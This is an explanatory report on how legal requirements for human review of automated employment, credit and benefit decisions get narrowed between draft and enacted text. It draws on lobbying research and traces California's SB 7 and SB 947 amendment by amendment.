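# Why human oversight requirements for automated decisions are weakened between proposal and law

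## What a human oversight mandate contains and where its text can change

Employers, insurers, lenders and public agencies use software to score and rank people when deciding who gets a job, a loan, a benefit or a treatment. A human oversight mandate is a legal duty to have a person supervise, review, approve or make decisions that involve such software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State allows its agencies some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact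 decisions receive "meaningful human review".

Those phrases impose different duties, and newer American bills use many others. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, found US bills that call for "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention". A sponsor can therefore keep the word "human" in every draft and still change nearly everything the human has to do. Dilution here means a change in a draft that applies the duty to fewer decisions, requires less of the reviewer, or makes the duty harder to enforce.

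### Four jobs for the human

These laws may give a person any of four jobs. The first is to decide the case, reading the file and reaching her own conclusion with or without the software's score. The second is to approve outcomes the software proposes, which take effect only when someone signs. The third is to hear appeals after an outcome has taken effect, usually at the request of the individual concerned. The fourth is to monitor a system that handles many cases and step in when something looks wrong.

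Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate such roles by how they contribute causally to a decision. Anyone who decides or approves is necessary, since the process yields no decision without them. A monitor is outside the normal process but can stop or reverse its outputs, and by the same test the same is true of someone who hears appeals. Monitoring need not happen in real time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes asynchronous oversight, in which people periodically review logs or audits.

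Moving a person from decider to one of the other three jobs may not weaken oversight. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is not an overseer, while a monitor with a real capacity to intervene may protect people better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Approval of each decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume rises, while monitoring is efficient but relies on vigilance that declines over time. Still, a change of job can leave a promise of human oversight with little substance. Khan warns that businesses can tell the public a human is somewhere in the process while pushing their workers into merely watching automated processes run.

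Lawmakers also want humans involved for different reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, protecting dignity, establishing who is accountable and adding friction. A manager who gives a dismissed worker a proper hearing may protect the worker's dignity without catching any errors.

### The eight parts

Whichever job the human has, a mandate has eight parts, and a drafter can alter one without touching the others.

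The trigger sets how much the software must contribute before the duty applies. California's new employment act, published by the news organisation CalMatters as *SB 947* (2026), provides that an employer "shall not rely solely on an ADS" when it disciplines or dismisses someone. An ADS, or automated decision system, is software whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces human judgement. A separate duty to bring in a human starts when the employer "primarily relies" on the output. Other drafts use "assist", which is much broader. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* uses "materially influence", which requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen reads this as somewhat narrower than Colorado's earlier wording, which required only that the output assisted the decision and was "capable of altering"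 the result.

A mandate also specifies which decisions it covers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Meaningful Human Review of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a bill on state agencies, opened with a very broad definition that covered any function with a "material impact on the rights, civil liberties, safety, or welfare of any individual". The Colorado General Assembly instead listed seven domains, from education to public benefits, and then exempted "low-stakes or routine decisions", advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention, among others. A list is easy to shorten, as when California's legislators struck the single word "deactivation", the platform companies' term for cutting off a worker's account, from a bill that also covered discipline and dismissal.

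Drafts range from letting any human review a decision to requiring a qualified reviewer. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires a deployer (the organisation that uses a system on people) to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If "authority" were removed, a reviewer might see an error but have no power to fix it.

The reviewer's duties are often the vaguest part of a mandate. Khan notes that Virginia requires only "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Colorado's reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have training for the task, understand the system's limitations and principal factors, and be someone who "does not default to the system output". Changing a verb can change the duty considerably. A spring 2026 committee analysis from the California Legislature describes a reviewer who must "conduct an independent investigation",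 while the enacted text requires a human to "corroborate the decision" and allows the employer to use the same data that produced the score. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, the Act's label for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that clear standards for effective oversight remain hard to define.

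A mandate can require human review before a decision causes harm or only afterward. The Illinois bill required "continuous meaningful human review" for as long as an agency used the software. In Colorado, the right to a review begins "when a consumer experiences an adverse outcome", so the reviewer hears appeals instead of approving decisions in advance. Only consumers who ask for a review get one.

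Some exceptions are plain exemptions. California, for example, lets a union contract waive the act if the contract itself protects workers from algorithmic management. Others are feasibility clauses, which keep the duty but limit it to what is practical. Colorado requires human review for consumers only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the European Commission's text of Article 14 requires providers to build oversight measures into a system "when technically feasible". The same article requires two competent people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but lifts that requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it "disproportionate". In those fields, a false match could deprive someone of their liberty. Khan also describes bills in which any human review of a document,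 which can be as little as a glance, frees the business from disclosing that it used AI.

A mandate's enforcement provisions determine who can make a business comply. The Colorado General Assembly wrote, "Nothing in this part 17 creates a new private right of action", so a person who never gets the review cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give a business sixty days to fix a violation that looks fixable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it needs four-tenths of one full-time employee. California's penalty is $500 per violation, which would be a small sum for a large employer. However, once there is proof that an ADS played a part in the decision, California's act requires the employer to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that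 it followed the rules.

The last thing that can change is the start date. Under *Article 113*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Act generally "shall apply from 2 August 2026". An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. A postponement can leave the wording of a duty unchanged but exempt the decisions made during the delay, in this case sixteen or twenty-four months.

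### When the text changes

In a US state, a member introduces a bill, committees hear and amend it, the full chamber debates and votes on it, and the second chamber repeats the process. The governor then signs or vetoes it. The text often changes before any recorded vote. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) page shows that the California bill's author amended it on 26 March, before the first committee vote, 3 to 1, on 8 April. A second committee passed it "as amended" on 20 April, by 7 to 2. After a veto, a sponsor can write a milder bill or a different one. SB 947 had a predecessor, SB 7, which passed both chambers in 2025 before Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

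A law's text can also change after it is signed. Colorado's legislature repealed and rewrote its AI law before the original took effect. The new bill was introduced on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), which left little time for public debate over its wording.

Agencies publish a draft rule, take public comment, and then issue a final version, often to fill a gap that the legislature left on purpose. Colorado's attorney general, for example, may issue rules on what "materially influence" means, after public notice, written comments and at least one hearing. A term that a statute leaves to an agency to define is a delegated definition, and it lets the agency widen or narrow the trigger again after the legislature has voted.

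In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament each settle on a position, and the three institutions then negotiate the final text behind closed doors in a trilogue. Both the Council and the Parliament must formally adopt the result. This process took about eight months for the Digital Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025 and the law's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

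### One employer, three triggers

An invented example shows how much the trigger affects the number of decisions a mandate covers. Suppose an employer dismisses 1,000 workers in a year. Software alone decides 50 of the dismissals. In 400, a manager acts mainly on a software score. In 300, the score is one input among several, and in the remaining 250 nobody uses software.

| How the employer reached the decision (invented figures) | Dismissals | "Solely" | "Primarily" | "Assist" |
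|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mainly on a score | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Score as one input | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| No software | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dismissals covered** | **1,000** | **50** | **450** | **750** |

Changing "assist" to "primarily" removes 300 of the 750 dismissals the law covered, or 40 per cent, and changing it to "solely" removes 700, or 93 per cent. Colorado's "materially influence" would cover between 450 and 750, depending on how many of the 300 mixed decisions the score affected.

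The boundaries between the rows are also unclear. The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* that there was no clear guidance on the tipping point between "solely" and "primarily" in California's 2025 bill. The counts can fall without an amendment. If the employer tells a manager to click "confirm" on each of the 50 automated dismissals, it can argue that a "solely" trigger now covers none of them. If it describes 100 of the 400 score-led decisions as having several inputs, the "primarily" count drops to 350.

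The trigger is still only one of eight parts. Suppose the "assist" version grants a review only to workers who ask, and one in ten does. It would then produce 75 reviews, compared with 450 under a "primarily" version that makes review automatic, even though the "assist" version covers more decisions.

### A scorecard for comparing drafts

Because the parts move separately, a fair comparison of two versions has to mark each one. Five marks are enough:

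- Kept: the later text has the same legal effect, even if the words differ.
- Narrowed: the part survives but reaches fewer decisions, demands less, or gives fewer people a way to enforce it. A later start date counts.
- Removed: the later text has nothing in its place.
- Left vague: the duty now turns on an open term, such as a feasibility clause or a delegated definition.
- Strengthened: the part reaches further, demands more or is easier to enforce.

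The marks cannot be added up to a total, because one removed enforcement clause may outweigh three strengthened duties. A change in timing can also cancel the effect of a generous trigger, as the example of the invented employer shows.

The first draft can also be an unreliable baseline for measuring how much a mandate was weakened. Sponsors who expect to compromise may ask for more than they want, and measuring from such a draft overstates the loss. The text of the Illinois bill, which called for continuous review of anything that bears on a person's welfare, doesn't show whether its sponsor hoped to pass it as written or was leaving room to bargain.

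Narrowing a law's text can also improve it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls Colorado's new trigger more precise than the old one, and National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes the revised law as "narrower and more operational". Both write for businesses that have to comply, which may bias their praise. But an attorney general with four-tenths of a staff position to enforce the law may well win more cases under a tight definition than under a broad one that every defendant can dispute.

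## Four explanations for weakening, and what studies of lobbying show

A scorecard can show that a mandate changed between two drafts, but not why. There are four main explanations. Firms that would pay for human review may get the text changed. Legislators may accept vaguer wording to win votes and leave an agency to supply the detail. Drafters may be correcting a first version that covered too much. Or they may have come to doubt that human review works. A single amendment can have several of these causes, and its authors and critics will often name different ones.

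### Organised interests

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Members of a large group benefit from a campaign whether or not they contribute, so most leave the work to others. Suppose a mandate would cost 100 large employers $1 million each and would be worth $20 each to 10 million job applicants. The applicants would gain $200 million in total, twice what the employers would lose. But each employer has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly any applicants would spend an afternoon writing to a legislator over $20.

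George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes this passage, adds that the tendency is stronger where technology changes quickly, where firms know more than their regulators and where a few companies hold most of the resources, and AI meets all three conditions.

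This theory doesn't always predict a weaker mandate. Stigler was interested in industries that want regulation because it keeps competitors out, and a large vendor might welcome a review duty that a start-up could not afford. People whose work depends on human review can organise too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists health care, financial services and lawyers among the entrenched groups whose economic interests AI seems likely to challenge. If organised interests decide the outcome, a mandate should be weakened less when a union or medical association wants it than when its beneficiaries are scattered borrowers or job applicants.

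### Bargaining and delegation

A legislator who wants a full rehearing of every automated decision and one who wants a quick check can both vote for "meaningful review". On this account, the law would not pass without vague wording.

Two political science books examine when legislators write detail into law and when they leave it to officials. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compared Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Writing detailed law takes committee time and expertise. Leaving the detail to an agency saves both, but Congress gives up some control. They found that Congress gives agencies less discretion when the president belongs to the other party. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan argued that legislators write more detail when they distrust the officials who will apply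 the law, have the staff and time to draft it, and can't rely on courts or other institutions to correct those officials later. Disagreement between two chambers leads to less detail, because each must accept what the other wants to include.

A good argument for delegation is that an agency can find out how employers or insurers use the software before it fixes a definition, and can revise the definition without a new statute. But delegation also lets lobbyists who lost in the legislature try again at the agency.

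### Correction

Some people see a narrower oversight requirement as a correction to an overly broad draft. First drafts often define software so broadly that they cover spreadsheets, calculators and shift-planning tools. Requiring someone to review the output of each would cost money and achieve little. It could even do harm, because a reviewer who must sign off hundreds of trivial outputs has less time for decisions that need careful review, such as dismissals. Governor Newsom cited excessive breadth as one of his reasons for vetoing California's SB 7. People who hold this view can also point out that the objectors are often the only people in the process who know how the tools work.

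Regulators appear to value that kind of information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Correction can therefore happen through lobbying, so it is hard to separate from the influence of organised interests.

### Doubt about the remedy

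The last explanation comes from critics who want more protection for the public. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and shift blame from the agency that chose the software to the employee who uses it. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, provide evidence on whether he is right.

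A drafter persuaded by this argument might drop a review requirement in good faith. But the problem that review was meant to solve would remain, so she would probably add something else, such as testing before use, independent audits, a ban on some uses, or tougher qualifications for the reviewer.

### How to tell them apart

Each explanation implies a different paper trail.

| Explanation | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
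|---|---|---|
| Organised interests | A request from affected firms that predates the change; cuts to the duties that cost them most | Firms did not ask for the change, or an organised group fought it and had the stronger position |
| Bargaining and delegation | An open term or delegated definition in place of a specific one, shortly before a vote the sponsor might lose | The sponsor already had the votes, or the new text is more precise |
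| Correction | Named examples of harmless tools, and an exemption that fits them | Serious decisions drop out as well, or enforcement shrinks |
| Doubt about the remedy | Evidence about how reviewers perform, and another safeguard in place of review | Nothing replaces the review |

Suppose an employers' association asks in March for a bill's trigger to be changed from "assist" to "primarily", complaining that the bill would cover payroll spreadsheets. The committee agrees in April. Organised interests and correction could both explain these facts. Asking whether a smaller change would have met the complaint helps to distinguish them. An exemption for spreadsheets would have met it, but the new trigger also removes the oversight requirement from every dismissal in which a score was one input among several. The complaint about spreadsheets cannot explain that part of the change.

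Stated reasons are weaker evidence than the text, since anyone who wants a mandate gone can cite harmless tools or inattentive reviewers.

### Comments on federal rules

Much of the research on influence studies US federal rulemaking, because it produces a proposed text, a set of dated requests and a final text. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that comments from business influenced the content of final rules and other comments did not. Business influence also grew with business's share of the commenters. Business supplied 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 6 per cent, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. It also cites a study of EPA standards on toxic air pollution for more than 100 industries, in which business supplied 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups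 4 per cent.

Firms also have advantages outside the comment file. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* summarises a study of 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic substances by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway* describes Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee's study of a later stage, when a White House office called OIRA reviews rules. They used plagiarism software to compare each rule before and after the review, and found that rules changed more when more groups lobbied the office. The Center, which favours stronger regulation, concludes that the process tends to help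 business lobbyists who want weaker protections.

Newer studies cover far more text, but their results are less clear-cut. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, assembled 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies and used language models to match comments with individual provisions. Agencies had taken wording directly from 10.8 per cent of the comments matched to provisions they modified, and from 26 per cent of those matched to provisions they added. Human checkers confirmed 80 per cent of a sample of these classifications. Spangher and colleagues also judged about 30 per cent of comments to contain specialist knowledge, which gives the correction explanation some indirect support.

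An agency can acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Love's study of 854 federal rules, as described by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court.

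The most useful caution comes from *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), which split EPA rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and followed 12,243 of them from proposal to final rule. Agency staff revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the rest. Most revisions fell on obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Within a single rulemaking, the link between comments and revision was too weak to distinguish from chance. Which side commenters took did not seem to matter either. Staff revised 62.3 per cent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 per cent of those with at least one supporter, a difference that was not statistically significant.

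So drafts often change in ways nobody requested, and a request that matches a change may not have caused it. However, these rules concern pollution, and Fan and Yao chose many of them because the rules drew heavy attention. Rates for employment or insurance rules could differ.

Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information in the federal AI proceedings. The comments give little support to some scholars' fear that companies gain control of regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. At equal length, submissions from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from individual businesses. Trade associations, which usually represent the same industries, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The researchers suggest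 that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms asserting their positions and associations providing the legal support.

Text-matching can miss lobbying that removes an oversight mandate, because a deletion leaves no new words to compare with a lobbyist's letter. Spangher and colleagues counted 70,279 proposed provisions that agencies dropped, about 43 per cent of those they could trace, but their figures on borrowed wording cover only provisions that agencies modified or added. Small edits are also hard to classify. When Fan and Yao checked their software by hand, they found that textual similarity could not reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones. Such software could easily score a change from "assist" to "solely" as a minor correction.

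### Copied amendments in the European Parliament

The best-known case of copied lobbying text is the GDPR. In early 2013 the website LobbyPlag compared amendments by members of the European Parliament with papers from companies and trade groups. Dozens of the amendments copied corporate papers word for word, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013). The Daily Dot counted 64 cases of identical text, from sources including eBay, Amazon and the US Chamber of Commerce. Among three British members, lobby text appeared in 25.45 per cent of Malcolm Harbour's amendments, 23.64 per cent of Sajjad Karim's and 22.73 per cent of Giles Chichester's, according to a briefing based on LobbyPlag in Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*.

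Identical wording shows where a sentence came from, which most studies of influence can't establish, but it doesn't show why the member used it. Harbour told The Independent that he had "consulted extensively". LobbyPlag's founder, Marco Maas, described a German member who had changed a provision for the worse and had no idea where the words had come from, because members have so many papers to read. That would be fairly pure influence. But a member who already disliked the proposal and borrowed ready-made language would produce the same text.

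Opponents also accused the members leading the privacy campaign of copying suggestions that suited them. Eva Lichtenberger, then a Green member, replied that the two sides were not balanced, because industry had sent hundreds of submissions and non-governmental groups had sent far fewer.

The 64 cases can't give a success rate either. Members eventually proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to the regulation, and an amendment has no effect until a majority adopts it.

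Researchers have since tried to automate the comparison. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) started from 104,996 amendments to 347 laws. A language model received the old and new wording of an amendment and wrote a sentence that a lobby in favour of the change might have put in a position paper. The researchers then looked for real position papers that resembled the sentence. This can catch a request that a member has reworded, which LobbyPlag's method would miss. However, the researchers applied the method only to 88,853 amendments that modified existing articles, and left out those that deleted an article entirely.

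### Interviews and press reports on AI policy

Private meetings leave few written records, so some researchers interview the people involved. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy experts, mostly in the United States. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) as an important channel of company influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control over information in 9. Only four named donations and gifts as an important channel at the time.

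The experts worried mainly that rules would be weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's concern. Some described tactics that resemble the amendments to oversight mandates: weak requirements inside a binding law, exemptions for particular companies, and attempts to move duties from a system's developer to the organisation that uses it. One former congressional staffer thought that extra technical staff in Congress, some of them partly funded by companies, made "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. Whether that effect is capture or correction depends on whether the extreme forms were a good idea.

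Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues use "capture" only for cases where industry influence produces an outcome against the public interest, and the experts named 14 goals that regulation might serve. So a researcher who calls an amendment capture has to show who asked for the change and defend a view of what the law was for.

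Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles published around the EU AI Act trilogues and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The most common cases involved narratives (above all that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape) and the evasion of existing law. News articles are a poor measure of how often capture occurs, because journalists are more likely to report a controversial meeting than a quiet one. But the cases do show which arguments companies and officials were making while negotiators settled the AI Act's text.

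Influence can start before there is a draft. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, to identify the assumptions about AI that participants shared. If senators already held the industry's view of what AI is and where it is heading, their first draft would reflect that view, and comparing it with later versions would not reveal the influence.

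### How much money is involved

Spending on AI lobbying has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put fees for AI-related federal lobbying at almost $130 million in 2025. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent on a year earlier. The two counts are inconsistent, because Oprysko's growth rate implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, but Bloomberg Government had earlier reported $37.2 million in the last quarter of that year as a record.

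More recent company disclosures show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year before, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). In Europe, the digital industry's yearly lobbying budget rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EUs roll back of digital rights*.

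Companies outside the AI industry also lobby on AI. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI at some point in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Software and services companies accounted for 30 per cent of them. The others came from industries such as health care, finance and manufacturing, which would have to find and pay the human reviewers.

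These totals show that firms can afford to contest a mandate, but not that any did, because they don't separate lobbying on human oversight from lobbying on data centres, copyright or export rules. POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight. The American totals cover only federal lobbying, while many of the mandates are in state bills.

### Why a match does not prove a cause

An amendment that gives a lobbyist what she asked for does not show that her lobbying caused it. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The drafter may have already planned the change, or a legislator, a union and a trade association may all have asked for it for different reasons. The lobbyist may also have asked because she expected to get it. *Policy Influence*, a study of public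 pressure campaigns, suggests that groups decide whether to mobilise partly according to how likely they think they are to succeed. A group that chooses its campaigns this way will tend to have a high success rate even if the campaigns have no effect.

It is just as easy to underestimate a firm's influence, because a firm whose public requests all failed may still have won the important one in a private meeting before the first draft was written.

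Studies that look only at enacted laws can also be misleading because they leave out bills that died early. For example, two states might each consider 20 bills that require human oversight. In the first, powerful employers kill the 16 strongest bills in committee, and the 4 mildest pass unchanged. In the second, where employers are weaker, only 4 bills die and 16 pass, 8 of them after amendments that narrow the requirement. Someone who compares the first and final versions of the enacted laws would find that none were weakened in the first state and half were in the second, and might wrongly conclude that employers have more influence in the second.

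Some evidence is stronger than a simple match between a lobbying request and the final law. If employers and unions asked for opposite changes to the same clause, the final text shows which side got its way, but not why. A dated draft can rule out a request as the cause of a change if the request arrived afterwards. If the drafters also loosened neighbouring clauses that nobody lobbied on, they were probably rewriting the whole bill for reasons of their own.

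## Successive bill versions in California and Colorado

California and Colorado publish each version of a bill with its date, so a reader can often find the day legislators narrowed a duty. California also allows a comparison of two similar bills on automated management, which Senator Jerry McNerney carried in 2025 and 2026 and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, and signed the second, SB 947. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before any of its duties took effect.

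### SB 7 and the veto

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7 in December 2024. His office said in *McNerney Introduces the ‘No Robo Bosses Act’ to Ensure Human Oversight* that the bill would stop employers from relying primarily on software for hiring, promotion, discipline or termination decisions without human oversight. His office did not mention hiring when it described the bill after the Senate passed it in June 2025, and it mentioned neither hiring nor promotion when it announced final passage in September.

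For the decisions it still covered, the 9 July version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) gave workers two rounds of human review. Before disciplining, dismissing or deactivating a worker, an employer had to have a human reviewer investigate and gather supporting information, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluations. The worker then had 30 days to appeal. On appeal, the employer had to pick a second reviewer who had played no part in the decision and had the authority and resources to overturn it. If that reviewer sided with the worker, the employer had 21 business days to provide a remedy, which the July amendments specified as the old job back at the same pay and schedule, or a clean personnel record.

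Two more rounds of amendments, on 2 and 5 September, removed most of this. The text that the California Legislature sent to Newsom contains no appeal. It bars employers from relying "solely" on software, where the July draft had said "primarily". An employer that relies primarily on the output must have someone review it, along with other relevant information, "if any". The September amendments also removed a ban on software that predicts workers' behaviour, a limit on using individual workers' data to set their pay, and the workers' right to sue. Employers still had to notify workers of a right to correct their data, even though no section of the bill granted that right any longer.

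The Assembly passed this version on 11 September by 45 votes to 17, according to the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025). Employers' remaining duties were mostly to notify workers before the software came into use and to notify job applicants. The bill also banned using customer ratings as the only or main input for employment decisions.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes in its analysis of SB 947, he wrote that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. He also called its restrictions overly broad and gave the customer-ratings ban as an example, because ratings can help an employer reward good work. Neither objection concerned human review. The September cuts had therefore removed the most protective parts of the bill but kept the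 parts he objected to.

### SB 947 starts again from a stronger draft

McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026. It left out both notices, as the veto message suggested, but otherwise returned to positions he had given up five months earlier. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the new bill "undoes many amendments taken in SB 7", and a comparison of the drafts confirms this. SB 947 restored the reviewer's investigation, the prediction ban, the pay rule and the right to sue. It also required review whenever the output helped in making the decision, whereas the last version of SB 7 required it only when an employer relied primarily on the output. The new bill kept the customer-ratings ban, although Newsom had singled it out.

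SB 947 did not restore the right to appeal. Instead, it added a ban on using the software's output against a worker if the employer could not corroborate it or the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

Legislators amended the bill eight times before passing it. The successive texts on CalMatters allow a date for each of the main changes.

| Date in 2026 | Main changes to SB 947 |
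|---|---|
| 22 April | The review duty now starts when the employer "primarily relies" on the output, instead of when the output assists |
| 14 May | The prediction ban shrinks to predictions meant for use in employment decisions, and no longer mentions personality or emotional state |
| 4 June | The $500 penalty now applies to each violation |
| 16 June | The customer-ratings ban, the pay rule and the workers' right to sue disappear |
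| 25 June | A broad exemption for work done for the federal government shrinks to aircraft development, defence, space and national security |
| 2 July | A ban on using software to "predict or take adverse action" against workers who exercise their rights becomes "predict and take" |
| 21 August | "Independent investigation" becomes "corroborate"; the prediction ban, deactivations and independent contractors drop out; employers gain a burden of proof; the start date moves to 1 July 2027 |

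By the end of August, legislators had again removed all four provisions that McNerney had revived and changed the trigger back to "primarily". The Chamber had regained every concession that the February draft had taken away. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

The June change to the federal exemption, however, strengthened the mandate by narrowing the exemption. The old wording covered any employer meeting a contractual requirement in its work for the federal government, which could have included a caterer at a federal office. The penalty and the burden of proof also changed in workers' favour.

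### From "investigate" to "corroborate"

The most important change to human oversight came on 21 August. Until then, the bill required a reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation and compile corroborating or supporting information". The enacted text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (2026) reproduces, requires the employer to have a human "corroborate the decision". That person may check it against the data behind the software's output or against other relevant information, so either source is enough. The act says the information "may include" personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews, but doesn't require the reviewer to look at any of them.

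The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) reads the duty both ways. It first tells employers that the human can use the data behind the output or other supporting information, which matches the act's text. It then concludes that a manager "will need to" review evaluations, files, work product and interviews. The act does not require this, though it would be good practice and a cautious employer may well do it.

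If a warehouse worker's scanner fails to record one item in five, the software may recommend dismissing her for a low scan rate. A reviewer who checks only the scan log will find the same low rate and can honestly report that the data support the recommendation. Someone conducting an independent investigation would probably talk to the worker or her supervisor and learn about the faulty scanner. The act forbids the employer to use output that the reviewer has found misleading, but a reviewer who has seen only the log has no reason to find it misleading.

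The worker would also find it harder to prove the error than under the earlier draft. Until 21 August, the bill would have let her request a copy of the last 12 months of her data, along with the software's output, any corroborating evidence and the name of the vendor. The act instead entitles her to "a meaningful, objective description" of her data. A description might tell her something she could have guessed, such as that the software used her scan rate.

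The act also sets no qualifications for the reviewer. SB 7's July draft had required the person who heard the appeal to be independent and have authority. SB 947 requires "a human", who could be the manager who wants to dismiss the worker.

Legislators had little help noticing the August change. No committee held a hearing on the new wording, because members adopted it on the Assembly floor nine days before the final Assembly vote. The Senate's last floor analysis, dated 30 August, lists eight changes the Assembly made, from removing contractors to setting a new start date. The list omits the change from "independent investigation" to "corroborate", although the analysis describes the new duty correctly further down. The analysis also quotes McNerney promising "independent verification" and a ban on predictive analysis, although the bill no longer contained either.

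*McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, a February release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, promised "human oversight and independent verification". After the final vote, his office dropped "independent" and announced "human oversight and verification". Both releases said this applied to employers that use software to "assist" in decisions, a condition the Senate had replaced in April.

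### What became of the ban on predictions

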